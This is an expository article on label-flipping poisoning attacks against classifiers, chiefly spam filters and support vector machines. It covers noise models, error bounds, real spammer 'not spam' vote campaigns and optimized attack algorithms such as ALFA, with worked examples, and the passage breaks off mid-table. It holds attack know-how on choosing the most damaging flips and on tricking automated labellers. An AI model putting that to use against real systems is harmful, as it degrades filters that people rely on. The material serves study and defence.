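# Random and optimized label-flipping attacks on classifiers

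## What label flipping is and who can do it

Label flipping is an attack in which someone changes some of the labels in the data a classifier learns from and leaves the rest of the data alone. Spam filtering is the standard example. The makers of a filter collect emails, label each one "spam" or "legitimate", and run a learning algorithm that produces a rule for sorting new mail. An attacker who gets spam labeled "legitimate" into that collection can change the rule without touching the filter's software.

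Labels also go wrong by accident, and the theory of accidental errors is older than the study of deliberate ones. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *BadLabel*, date the first label-flipping attacks to 2010, when researchers deliberately labeled harmless emails as spam. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011) studied the same threat against a widely used type of classifier. Research on attacks differs from research on accidental errors in who or what decides which labels are wrong, and this difference matters a good deal.

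A training set consists of n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is the input, such as the word counts of an email, and yᵢ is its label. In binary classification, each label is −1 or +1; here, +1 means spam. The learning algorithm uses the training set to produce a function f, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted label for x. A label flip replaces the correct yᵢ with −yᵢ without changing xᵢ. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) represents this with a variable zᵢ that is either 0 or 1. The new label is yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ), so setting zᵢ to 1 flips the label. The flip budget L is the maximum number of labels the attacker may flip. The flip rate η is the fraction of training labels that are wrong, so an attacker who uses a budget of 20 to flip 20 of 200 correct labels produces η = 0.1.

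The usual measure of damage is clean test error, the share of correctly labelled, unseen examples that the trained classifier gets wrong. If a tenth of the labels in a data set are wrong, a perfect classifier disagrees with a tenth of the labels but has a clean test error of zero. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) calls error against the truth "risk" and error against possibly corrupt labels "disagreement rate". Someone who has only corrupt labels can estimate the disagreement rate but cannot measure the risk directly. On a test set with equal numbers from both classes, random guessing gives a clean test error of 50%, so that figure is the natural benchmark for a ruined classifier.

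### The attacker's aim, knowledge and power

Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, call an attack untargeted if it degrades predictions over a wide range of inputs, and targeted if it changes the prediction for particular inputs or people. Untargeted attacks are also called availability attacks because they make the classifier useless to everyone. In a simple example from Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, the adversary flags every legitimate email as spam while the defender is gathering data, and the resulting filter may block all legitimate mail. A targeted attacker might only want one competitor's invoice to go to the junk folder.

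Most work on chosen flips, where the attacker selects which examples to mislabel based on the damage this does, assumes the availability aim. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) define the attacker's problem as raising the classification error as far as possible by changing at most L labels. Finding the best set of flips is computationally intractable in general, so they search for good approximations. They also assume the attacker has perfect knowledge of the learning system and the whole training set, and they count every flip equally toward the limit.

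Both assumptions favour the attacker. A person who sees only his own submissions to a spam filter knows far less, and marking a blatant fraud as legitimate may well be more likely to be discovered than mislabelling a newsletter. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues assumed full knowledge to measure the largest loss an attacker could cause, and they left partial knowledge to later work. Their results are best read as estimates of what a very well-informed attacker can do with a given budget.

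A label-flipping attacker can change only the labels. Much of the wider literature on poisoning (tampering with training data) considers attackers who can do more. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the SpamBayes filter useless, and they also built a focused attack that stopped a victim from receiving one specific email. Both attacks depend on the content of the emails. The attacker fills real spam with words from legitimate mail, and those messages are correctly labeled as spam.

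Suppose that chance decides which examples an adversary may corrupt, and that a learner must get its error below ε. If the adversary may replace both the example and its label, no learning algorithm can succeed once the corruption rate reaches ε/(1 + ε), a classic result that Diochnos reproduces. For a target error of 5%, that rate is about 4.8%. If the adversary may change only labels, learning remains possible at rates arbitrarily close to one half. This guarantee does not cover an attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt.

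### From accidental errors to chosen flips

Researchers usually sort accidental errors by what the probability of a flip depends on. Under uniform noise, also called symmetric noise or random classification noise, every label flips with the same probability η. A faulty export script that reverses one label in twenty, regardless of the email, would produce uniform noise.

Under class-conditional noise, the probability that a label is wrong depends on the item's true class. For example, recipients might leave a fifth of their spam unreported but almost never report a legitimate message. If the filter's makers treat unreported mail as legitimate, they mislabel a fifth of the spam but hardly any of the legitimate mail. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen warn of a similar problem in *The War Against Spam*, an account of Google's email filtering. If fewer than half of recipients report a new form of spam,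 they write, most of it could enter the training data as non-spam.

With instance-dependent noise, the chance that a label is wrong also depends on the example's features. Bulk newsletters, for example, are mislabeled far more often than crude phishing messages because some recipients want them and others do not. These errors tend to collect near the boundary between the classes, where honest people have trouble telling which class an example belongs to.

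None of these descriptions involves anyone who looks at the data and chooses which examples to corrupt. Diochnos distinguishes poisoning from noise by two features: a poisoner has a budget and selects the examples, whereas noise has no budget set in advance and chance determines where corruption can happen. Malicious classification noise is an intermediate model that is easy to confuse with a full attack. For each example, a biased coin flip determines whether the adversary can corrupt it, and the adversary then decides whether to do so. The adversary can act maliciously at every opportunity but cannot seek out the examples that matter most.

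A chosen-flip attacker can do that. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared two crude selection rules with uniform random flips and their own optimized attack. One rule flips the examples nearest the classifier's boundary, which imitates a careless labeller who gets hard cases wrong. The other flips the examples furthest from the boundary, which imitates a malicious labeller who gives wrong answers to easy ones. Zhang and colleagues report that their own attack on deep networks also tends to pick examples far from the boundary, and that the flipped examples form clusters, a pattern an honest annotator would seldom produce.

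### The support vector machine

Much of the early work on chosen flips concerns the support vector machine (SVM), whose structure explains why the position of a flipped example matters. A linear SVM computes f(x) = w·x + b, where w contains one weight for each feature and b is a constant. With two features, the points where f(x) = 0 form a straight line that separates the two predictions. The lines f(x) = +1 and f(x) = −1 run parallel to it on either side. The strip between them is the margin, and its width is 2/‖w‖, so smaller weights give a wider margin.

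Training minimises the sum

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The left-hand term favours a wide margin. The right-hand term adds up the hinge loss, which is zero for an example on the correct side and outside the margin, and grows linearly as the example moves in the wrong direction. A spam email far from the boundary, with f(x) = 3, has a loss of max(0, 1 − 3) = 0 under its correct label of +1. Flipping the label raises the loss to 1 + 3 = 4 before any retraining. A borderline spam email with f(x) = 0.2 has a loss of 0.8 under the correct label and 1.2 after a flip. Flipping the easy example therefore adds ten times as much loss. Retraining has to respond to that extra loss, but whether the new boundary is worse on unseen mail also depends on all the other examples.

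The constant C sets the weight of margin violations relative to margin width. Raising C reduces violations by narrowing the margin, so the classifier also fits wrong labels more closely. Lowering C allows more violations and reduces the influence of any single label.

The trained classifier can also be written as f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b, where each αᵢ lies between 0 and C. Examples that are correctly classified and outside the margin have αᵢ = 0, and deleting one would not change the classifier. The examples with positive αᵢ are the support vectors, and only they determine the boundary. An example inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary gets the full weight C. A single flip can therefore turn an example that had no influence into a support vector with maximum weight that shifts the boundary in the wrong direction, although the cap at C limits its influence.

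The function k is the kernel, which measures the similarity between two examples. The linear kernel is the product x·xᵢ, and it gives the straight boundary described above. A flip can only shift or tilt that boundary, but a tilt affects predictions everywhere. The RBF, or Gaussian, kernel is exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which equals 1 when two examples coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. With this kernel, f is a sum of bumps centred on the support vectors, positive around those labelled +1 and negative around those labelled −1, so the boundary can curve or enclose separate regions. A flipped support vector adds a bump of the wrong sign around itself, and several flips close together can change the predicted class across a whole region.

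### Who can reach the labels

Outsiders have set labels in working systems on a large scale. There seems to be no public account of an outsider computing the most damaging flips and submitting them.

User feedback is the clearest way for an attacker to flip labels. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker who has an ordinary email account with the same spam filter as everyone else and mislabels the messages that arrive there. Taylor and colleagues confirm that, when they wrote, Google's sender-reputation scores and rule learning relied heavily on users clicking "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". They also mention spammers who created thousands of accounts to send spam, and such accounts could also be used to mislabel messages.

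In June 2010 Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft had sued Boris Mizhen, a Connecticut spammer, and several of his companies. Microsoft alleged that they had sent unwanted mail to its customers and gamed its filters by using phony accounts to mark messages as "not spam". An associate of Mizhen's replied that the messages were not spam. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied spammers who used bots to control large collections of compromised webmail accounts and had them vote "not spam" on incoming spam. *Spam or ham?*, their paper, calls this a vote gaming attack. It let spammers keep sending from the same IP addresses for longer.

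The best evidence from inside a provider is Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). He wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He did not say what share of the training labels they affected or whether the filter got worse. He recommends, among other countermeasures, limiting how many examples each user can contribute, which in effect caps L.

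In all three accounts, labels are flipped only from spam to legitimate, which probably benefits the spammers whose mail gets through. Neither of the standard models fits these flips well. They are certainly not random, but the people behind them had little reason to care about the filter's overall accuracy.

An attacker could also flip labels through services that ask users to check a classifier's answers. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues give the example of PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that asked users to validate its decisions on submitted samples and used the replies to update its classifier. They suggest that an attacker could exploit this process but report no case of abuse.

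The people a classifier is meant to detect may also supply its training data. Crowdturfing sites pay crowds of workers to spread spam or fake popularity on social networks. In *Man vs. Machine*, Wang, Wang and colleagues built detectors for such workers on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service, and took 28,947 worker accounts from the public records of two of these sites. The sites' operators control those records, so they could add ordinary Weibo users to them and cause the detector's makers to label those users as paid workers.

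When Wang and colleagues simulated this attack, the share of normal users whom the detector wrongly flagged rose as the number of innocent accounts approached the number of real workers. The increase was more than 10 percentage points for decision trees and random forests, and less than 5 for one of their SVMs. The innocent accounts in these simulations were chosen at random. Choosing accounts with a particular trait, such as tweets that often drew comments, raised the share further. Strictly speaking, the operator adds mislabelled examples and flips no existing label. The attack also has a drawback, because padding the records makes it harder for the site's own customers to find qualified workers.

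A more recent method exploits automatic labellers. Builders of malware detectors often take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through many antivirus engines. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Trust under siege*, show how to plant a minimal malicious pattern in a benign Android app so that the engines label it as malware. The app remains harmless, so it enters the training set under the wrong label. Because the attacker has to alter the file slightly, this too falls just outside the definition of a label flip. Something similar may already have happened outside research. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a case, credited to McAfee's researchers, in which some mutated ransomware samples on VirusTotal received the label of the original ransomware family even though they would not run.

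## Why random flips largely cancel and chosen flips do not

Suppose a learner has a fixed list of candidate classifiers and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels. This is the simplest form of empirical risk minimization, which in general means choosing the classifier with the lowest average loss on the training set. The loss here is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, so counting disagreements is enough to work out the effect of a label flip.

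Take a classifier with clean test error e, and flip each label with probability η. The classifier may be wrong about an example whose label is correct, which happens with probability (1 − η)e. Or it may be right about an example whose label is wrong, which happens with probability η(1 − e). Adding the two gives

disagreement rate = (1 − η)e + η(1 − e) = η + (1 − 2η)e.

With η = 0.2, a perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of the labels, one with 10% error disagrees with 26%, and one with 30% error disagrees with 38%. As long as η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so a lower true error always means a lower disagreement rate. The best candidate therefore still has the lowest disagreement rate, even if no candidate is perfect.

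*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) builds its theory of random label noise on this relation. Its running example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past inspections, some of which missed hidden contraband or found someone else's contraband on an innocent traveller. At a flip rate of η = 1/2, the inspection results don't help identify smugglers. Above 1/2, the ranking of rules reverses, so the worst rule looks best.

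Comparing the true classifier with any other classifier also shows why random flips cancel. Where the two make the same prediction, a label counts equally for or against both, so only the labels in the region where they differ affect which one fits the data better. Each correct label there favours the true classifier, so the other fits better only if more than half the labels in that region are wrong. Random flips are spread over the data, so in any sizeable region only about a fraction η of the labels are wrong, and the correct ones outnumber them.

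### Why more noise calls for more data

The formula describes averages, but a learner has only a sample. Noise shrinks the gap in measured error between a perfect classifier and one with true error e from e to (1 − 2η)e. At η = 0.45, a classifier with 10% error disagrees with only one more label per hundred than a perfect one does. The random error in a measured rate falls with the square root of the sample size, so the learner needs four times as much data to detect a gap half as wide.

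For N candidates, one of them perfect, Angluin and Laird proved that a sample of a certain size is enough to get the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. As Diochnos states the theorem, the size is

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

A learner who knows only an upper bound on η uses that bound instead. For 101 candidates, with ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives about 18,500 examples at η = 0.2, 166,000 at η = 0.4 and 16.6 million at η = 0.49. These figures are higher than necessary, because Laird later found a tighter bound that grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε². The formula includes the logarithm of N because with more candidates, it is more likely that one will fit the wrong labels by chance.

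### Twenty flips on a line

A hundred evenly spaced points are numbered from 1 to 100. The correct label is −1 for points 1 to 50 and +1 for points 51 to 100. Each candidate classifier has a threshold t and predicts −1 up to point t and +1 beyond it. The true threshold is 50, so a classifier with threshold t misclassifies |t − 50| points. Twenty of the labels are then flipped.

If the 20 flips are chosen at random, the true threshold disagrees with exactly 20 labels. A threshold at 60 misclassifies points 51 to 60, where on average two of the ten labels have flipped. It agrees with those two labels and disagrees with the other eight, so it has 26 disagreements on average, as the formula predicts. It has fewer disagreements than the true threshold only if at least six of those ten labels are flipped, which has a probability of about 0.4%. Small shifts are much more likely. Point 51 flips one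 time in five, and then a threshold at 51 has fewer disagreements than one at 50. The best-fitting threshold in a particular sample may therefore be a little above or below 50, but it is seldom far from it.

An attacker with the same budget can flip the 20 positives nearest the threshold, points 51 to 70. A threshold at 70 then fits all 100 labels, so the learner picks it, and its clean error is 20%.

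The attacker can cause nearly twice as many errors by leaving the nearest positives alone. Suppose he flips the 20th to the 39th positives, which are points 70 to 89. The true threshold, 50, makes 20 training errors. A threshold at 89 fits every flipped label and misclassifies only the 19 positives from 51 to 69, fewer errors than any other threshold makes. The learner therefore chooses 89 and is wrong about 39 of the 100 points. The attack works because flipped labels outnumber correct ones by 20 to 19 between the two thresholds. If he flipped points 71 to 90 instead, thresholds 50 and 90 would tie at 20 errors each, and the outcome would depend on how the learner breaks ties.

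The learner can detect little of this from the training labels. Angluin and Laird pointed out that under random noise the true rule disagrees with the labels at rate η, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates is an estimate of η. After the attack on the nearest positives, this estimate is zero and the data look clean. After the other attack it is 19%, almost exactly the real flip rate, but the classifier that achieves this lowest disagreement has an error rate of 39%.

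A learner who knew that the budget was 20 flips could limit its error. After the attack that moves the threshold to 89, only thresholds 50, 88, 89 and 90 disagree with 20 labels or fewer, so the learner could rule out the rest. If it then chose 70, its error would be at most 20% whichever of the four was true.

### The limit of twice the budget

If a learner minimises disagreements with its training labels, and some candidate c agrees with all the correct labels, then L flips can cause at most 2L mistakes on the training sample. After the attack, c disagrees only with the flipped labels, of which there are at most L. The learner's choice h has the fewest disagreements, so it also disagrees with at most L of the labels it was given. At most L of those labels are wrong, so h disagrees with at most 2L of the correct labels.

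The training examples on which h gives the wrong answer fall into two groups. The attacker flipped the labels in the first group, which has at most L examples. He left the labels in the second group alone, so h disagrees with the training set on each of them, which can also happen at most L times. The total is therefore at most 2L. If the best candidate already makes k mistakes on the correct labels, the same argument gives a bound of k + 2L.

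The error on unseen data can exceed 2L/n, where n is the number of training examples, because the training sample never matches the population perfectly. The excess shrinks as n grows if the class of candidate classifiers is limited enough. For a classifier flexible enough to memorise its training set, the bound on its error on the sample is a poor guide to its error on new data.

In some cases no learning rule can do better. Suppose that 40% of all mail is identical copies of one newsletter, and the attacker flips the labels on half of them, which is 20% of all training labels. Half the copies are now labeled "spam" and half "legitimate", and the training data would look the same whichever label was correct. A filter that gives every copy the same label must therefore be wrong for one of the two possible correct labels, with a clean error of 40%. Labeling each copy by coin toss would reduce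 the expected error to 20%.

### Choosing which examples to flip

A label-flipping attacker chooses which examples to touch and what to do to their labels. Under malicious classification noise, chance selects the examples and the attacker controls only what happens to their labels. Diochnos presents a theorem by Sloan that in this model the learner needs no more data than under random noise, for any noise rate below one half.

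The proof starts from a sample in which the adversary has flipped every label he could, which is just random noise. With enough data, the true classifier disagrees with fewer of these labels than any bad classifier does. If the adversary then restores some of the correct labels, each restoration removes one disagreement from the true classifier's count. It removes at most one from a bad classifier's count, and adds one if that classifier had agreed with the flipped label. The true classifier's lead therefore never shrinks. Since restoring labels never helps the adversary, his strongest attack is to flip every label he can, which produces the random noise the learner could already handle.

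This argument needs a candidate that is right everywhere. Suppose instead that the best candidate is wrong on 10% of inputs and a rival is wrong on a different 12%. With η = 0.2, the adversary can flip 20% of the labels where the rival is wrong and leave the rest alone. The best candidate then disagrees with 12.4% of the labels and the rival with 9.6%, so the rival wins. This adds only two percentage points of error. In general, if the best candidate has error e, selective flipping can raise the error to about e/(1 − 2η) at most, or 16.7% here.

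An adversary who can also pick the examples does far more harm. Diochnos shows this with symmetric Boolean functions, which classify strings of n zeros and ones using only the number of ones. For this class, a learner can easily minimise disagreements with the training labels by grouping the examples by their number of ones and taking a majority vote in each group. This procedure learns the true function efficiently under random noise.

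Suppose the learner's error must stay below ε and the attacker may flip slightly more than a fraction ε/2 of the labels. The attacker picks groups that together make up just over a fraction ε of all inputs and flips a bare majority of the labels in each. The vote is then wrong in all of those groups, so the error is at least ε. If the target error is 10% and the attacker may flip 6% of the labels, the attack works once the inputs have about 1,600 features, because no single group then holds more than 2% of the inputs.

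Diochnos calls the result catastrophic, a strong word for an error just over 10%, but the same construction works for any ε below one half. An attacker who can flip a little over a quarter of the labels can therefore push the error to nearly 50%. A larger sample protects the learner against random noise, but here the attacker flips a fixed share of the labels, and a larger sample makes the attack more certain to succeed.

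### Malicious and nasty noise

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li derive the limit of ε/(1 + ε) on the rate of malicious noise, where the adversary may replace randomly selected examples entirely. Equivalently, malicious noise at rate η can force an error of η/(1 − η) on a learner that outputs a deterministic classifier.

The proof uses an input v that makes up, say, 25% of the data and that two possible target classifiers label differently. At η = 0.2, genuine copies of v make up 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of the training data. The adversary controls another 20% and fills it with copies of v that have the wrong label. The training data then contain v equally often with each label, so the learner cannot determine which is correct. An adversary limited to flipping labels could change only a randomly selected fifth of the naturally occurring copies of v, so wrongly labeled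 copies would make up 5% of the data and correctly labeled copies 20%.

The literature on attacks has sometimes blurred this distinction. In their paper on support vector machines, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues give lower bounds on test error of η/(1 − η) under stochastic label noise and 2η under adversarial label noise. The first matches the bound that Kearns and Li proved for replaced examples, but it is wrong for ordinary random flips. At η = 0.2 it would mean an error of at least 25%, whereas Angluin and Laird's theorem shows that the learner can make its error as low as it likes with enough data. Kearns and Li obtain the same bound for random label noise in one special case, where the learner asks for examples of only one class. The 2η figure matches the worst case for chosen flips.

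Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) introduced the model closest to a poisoning attack in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*. Their adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt, and may replace those examples entirely. Chosen flips are the case where the adversary may change only labels, formally called nasty classification noise. The proof of the 2L limit also covers replaced examples, so an adversary who can already choose which examples to corrupt does not raise the limit by rewriting them. In the 1999 conference version, they also showed that efficient algorithms exist for a fairly wide family of classes despite nasty noise.

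The table compares the models at η = 20%, assuming unlimited data, a hypothesis class that contains the true classifier, the worst-case input distribution, and deterministic predictions.

| Model | Who picks the examples | What happens to them | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance | The label flips | None |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance | The adversary flips the label or leaves it | None |
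| Malicious noise | Chance | The adversary replaces the whole example | η/(1 − η) = 25% |
| Nasty classification noise (chosen flips) | The adversary | The adversary flips the label | 2η = 40% |

An adversary who can change only labels does no lasting harm by flipping them at random, but can cause an error of twice the flip rate by choosing which examples to flip. Choosing the examples seems to add less for an adversary who can replace whole examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) proves that certain efficient learners that withstand malicious noise at rate η can be converted into learners that withstand nasty noise at rate η/2. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, that loss of a factor of two is unavoidable.

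### Where the reassuring result stops

Random flips are harmless to the ranking of rules only if the flip rate is below one half for every input, not just on average. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, both truly positive. One makes up 10% of the data and has the wrong label 60% of the time. The other makes up 90% and has the wrong label 48% of the time. The average flip rate is 49.2%, so the true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that wrongly classifies the rarer input as negative disagrees with only 47.2%, so a learner that minimizes disagreement would prefer it. A new form of spam that fewer than half of its recipients report, the case that worried Taylor and colleagues at Google, could mislead a filter in the same way without an attacker changing any labels.

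The result also assumes that the learner can find the candidate with the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird proved that this can be computationally intractable even for very simple rules, such as "positive if all of these features are present". An efficient method for finding the best such rule on arbitrary labelled data would also solve the vertex cover problem, which asks whether some k points in a network touch every link and has no known efficient solution. This difficulty is specific to minimizing disagreements, since they also gave an efficient algorithm that learns the same rules under random noise by testing the features one at a time.

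Other classes may have no efficient learning algorithm that tolerates random flips. A parity function, which indicates whether the number of ones among certain features is odd or even, is easy to learn without noise. Diochnos notes that researchers widely believe learning it with random label noise is computationally hard, and several cryptographic schemes depend on that belief. A large enough sample still contains enough information to identify the true function, but no efficient way to extract it is known.

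Most practical learners minimise a convex loss instead of the number of mistakes. This loss is smooth or piecewise linear and has no suboptimal local minima where a search could get stuck. The disagreement formula does not carry over to convex losses, because the loss from a flipped label depends on how confidently the classifier contradicts it. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) studied boosters, which build a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules. The boosters they studied, including the widely used AdaBoost, set the weights by reducing a convex loss. For every such booster and every flip rate above zero, they constructed a data set that the booster learns without noise but on which random flips hold its accuracy to 50%, even if training is stopped early.

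In their construction, each example has two features, and the classifier's score is f(x) = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. One example lies at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. The correct label of all four is +1, and the first feature alone classifies them all correctly. With γ = 0.05, ten copies of each example and one label flipped in each set of ten, AdaBoost's exponential loss, exp(−y f(x)), is lowest at about α₁ = 1.27 and α₂ = 2.01. The two examples at (γ, −γ) then score 0.05 × (1.27 − 2.01), or about −0.04, so half the examples are misclassified.

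The loss on the flipped copy at (1, 0) grows exponentially with α₁, which keeps α₁ small. The booster can still reduce the loss at (γ, 5γ) by raising α₂, and it does so until it misclassifies the two examples at (γ, −γ). A learner that minimized the number of mistakes would keep the first feature and disagree with four of the forty labels.

Long and Servedio built their data set for a particular loss and flip rate, so ordinary data may not behave this way. But the disagreement formula does not guarantee protection for a learner that minimises a convex loss, such as an SVM with its hinge loss, even when the flips are random.

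## Choosing which labels to flip against a support vector machine

An attacker can find the most damaging flips on a line of 100 points by inspection. Against an SVM with dozens of features he needs a search method, and researchers have proposed several since 2011. They all start from the same problem. The attacker picks indicators zᵢ, each 0 or 1, to

maximise the clean test error of f, where

- f is the SVM trained on the labels yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ), and
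- Σ zᵢ ≤ L.

The condition on f makes the problem hard. No formula gives f directly from the flips, because the learner finds f by minimising its own loss on the labels it receives. The attack is therefore a bilevel problem, with the learner's optimisation nested inside the attacker's. The attacker has to train an SVM to find out what a single set of flips would do.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried brute force to find the true optimum and compare their own method with it. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, so even at a million SVMs per second the search would take more than 200 quadrillion years. Their version of the problem also gives each flip its own cost and caps the total, so it could represent an attacker for whom some flips are riskier than others. In their experiments every flip costs 1.

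The attacker also needs a substitute for clean test error, since he cannot see all future data. In a paper first published in *Neurocomputing* in 2015, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues train the SVM on the flipped labels, then compute its training objective (the margin term plus C times the total hinge loss) with the original labels. The attacker looks for the flips that maximize this sum.

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) objects to maximising hinge loss when the real aim is to increase classification error. Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the total loss is an upper bound on the number of mistakes, but it can rise without any more mistakes being made. One mistake with yf(x) = −9 has a loss of 10, the same as the total for eight mistakes with yf(x) = −0.25, so an attacker who only maximises hinge loss has no reason to prefer the eight.

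### Flips that cancel each other out

The strategy that needs the least computation is to train the SVM once, rank the labels by how much loss each flip would add, and flip the top L. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert call this kind of greedy strategy ineffective because any flip may change the classifier used for the ranking.

In a small example of what can go wrong, eight emails each have a single feature, a score x. The four spam emails have scores of 2, 4, 9 and 10, and the four legitimate ones have scores of −2, −4, −6 and −10. With C = 1, a linear SVM learns f(x) = x/2 and classifies all eight correctly. The attacker may flip two labels.

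Flipping the label at 10 or −10 raises that email's loss from 0 to 6, more than any other flip would, so the greedy attacker flips those two. After retraining, the SVM is f(x) = (2x − 3)/15. The boundary has moved only from 0 to 1.5, and all eight emails are still on the correct side. Both flips flatten the slope, but they push the boundary in opposite directions.

If the attacker flips 9 and 10 instead, the SVM learns f(x) = −1 for every input. It classifies all mail as legitimate, so it gets all four spam emails wrong. The flip at 9 looked less harmful than the flip at −10 when each was judged alone against the original SVM, but it works together with the flip at 10.

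Retraining after every flip does not fully solve this. Suppose the learner in the 100-point threshold example breaks ties in favour of the threshold nearest the middle. An attacker who always makes the flip that adds the most errors can then add only one error at a time. If he starts with point 51, he continues with 52, 53 and so on, and causes 20 errors after 20 flips. Flipping points 70 to 89 instead causes 39 errors, but the first 19 of those flips have no effect until he makes the last one, so an attacker choosing one flip at a time has no reason to start with them.

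### Tilting the boundary

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed the earliest of these search methods in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*. It generates many sets of flips by a partly random rule, trains an SVM on each, and keeps the set that causes the highest error. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later revised it under the name ALFA-tilt. In their version the attacker first trains an SVM on the correct labels, then gives each example a score

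vᵢ = αᵢ/C − β₁sᵢ − β₂qᵢ

and flips the L examples with the lowest scores.

The αᵢ in the score is the example's weight in the original SVM, so αᵢ/C is 0 if the example is outside the margin on the correct side and 1 if it is inside the margin or on the wrong side. The quantity sᵢ is yᵢf(xᵢ) divided by the largest value of yᵢf(xᵢ) in the training set, and it measures how confidently the SVM classifies the example correctly. The quantity qᵢ is the same measure for a second classifier whose coefficients the attacker draws at random. Both β₁ and β₂ are usually 0.1.

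With these settings, αᵢ/C affects the score most. An easy spam email with αᵢ = 0, sᵢ = 0.9 and qᵢ = 0.8 scores −0.17, while an email the SVM gets slightly wrong, with αᵢ = C, sᵢ = −0.1 and the same qᵢ, scores 0.93. The attacker therefore flips the easy email first. Once mislabeled, it will probably become a support vector and pull the boundary towards itself.

The attacker uses a random classifier to coordinate the flips. Suppose it labels the upper half of a two-dimensional plot positive and the lower half negative. The score then favours flipping positive examples near the top and negative examples near the bottom. These flips add negative labels at the top and positive labels at the bottom, and both groups turn the boundary in the same direction. Flips spread evenly over both halves would largely cancel out. Since the attacker doesn't know which direction does the most harm, he draws a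 new random classifier for each trial, retrains, and keeps the most harmful result after N trials.

The original method judged each trial by test error. ALFA-tilt instead uses the angle between the clean SVM's weight vector w and the corrupted SVM's weight vector w′, because a larger angle means more changed predictions if data are spread evenly in feature space. For data spread equally in every direction around a point that both boundaries pass through, two linear classifiers disagree on a share of inputs equal to the angle between them divided by 180°, so a turn of 45° would change a quarter of the predictions. But the angle does not depend on the bias b, so a boundary that shifts without turning counts as undamaged, no matter how many predictions the shift changes.

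The formula printed for this step, Equation 27, appears to have the wrong sign. It tells the attacker to maximise

⟨w′, w⟩ / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖),

which is the cosine of the angle. The cosine is largest when the boundary has not turned at all. If one trial turns the boundary by 10° and another by 80°, the cosines are about 0.98 and 0.17, so an attacker who follows the formula literally keeps the weaker attack. The pseudocode repeats the instruction. The stated aim requires minimising the cosine, and *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) likewise describes ALFA-tilt as working on the tilt of the boundary. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues probably used the correct sign in their experiments, where ALFA-tilt did far more harm than random flips.

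The method trains one SVM at the start and another for each trial. The trials don't depend on each other, so they are easy to run on several machines at once, but no trial uses the results of earlier ones to choose better labels to flip.

### ALFA

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's method, the adversarial label flip attack (ALFA), avoids the nested problem by replacing the attacker's aim with one that is easier to optimise. It looks for a set of labels that the original SVM would consider badly wrong but that an SVM trained on them would consider right. In symbols, ALFA minimises

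½‖w‖² + C Σ [loss of the new SVM on the flipped data − loss of the original SVM on the flipped data],

where the "flipped data" include all n examples, with up to L wrong labels. The new SVM's part of this expression is exactly what the learner minimises in training anyway. Attacker and learner therefore want the same thing from the new SVM, and the two levels merge into a single minimisation over flips and classifier together.

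The merged problem still involves yes-or-no choices, so ALFA first lets each flip indicator qᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. It then alternates between two standard problems:

1. With the classifier held fixed, find the best flips. This is a linear program, which means that both the objective and the constraints are linear in the unknowns.
2. With the flips held fixed, find the best classifier. This is a quadratic program and amounts to ordinary SVM training with weighted examples.

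No step can raise the objective, so the alternation converges. The attacker then flips the labels with the largest qᵢ.

If every flip counts equally toward the attacker's budget, the linear program reduces to ranking the examples. The extra loss from flipping an example is its loss with the wrong label minus its loss with the correct one. ALFA computes this extra loss under the original SVM and under the new one, then picks the L examples where it drops the most from the original to the new.

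ALFA begins by setting all of the new SVM's losses to zero, so its first ranking depends only on the original SVM. In the eight-email example, it therefore starts with the same choice as the greedy attacker, 10 and −10, and training gives f(x) = (2x − 3)/15. The table gives the figures for its next ranking.

| Score x | Correct label | Extra loss from a flip, original SVM | Extra loss from a flip, new SVM | Drop |
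|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | spam | 6.00 | 2.13 | 3.87 |
| 9 | spam | 5.50 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| 4 | spam | 3.00 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 2 | spam | 2.00 | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| −2 | legitimate | 2.00 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| −4 | legitimate | 3.00 | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| −6 | legitimate | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −10 | legitimate | 6.00 | 2.53 | 3.47 |

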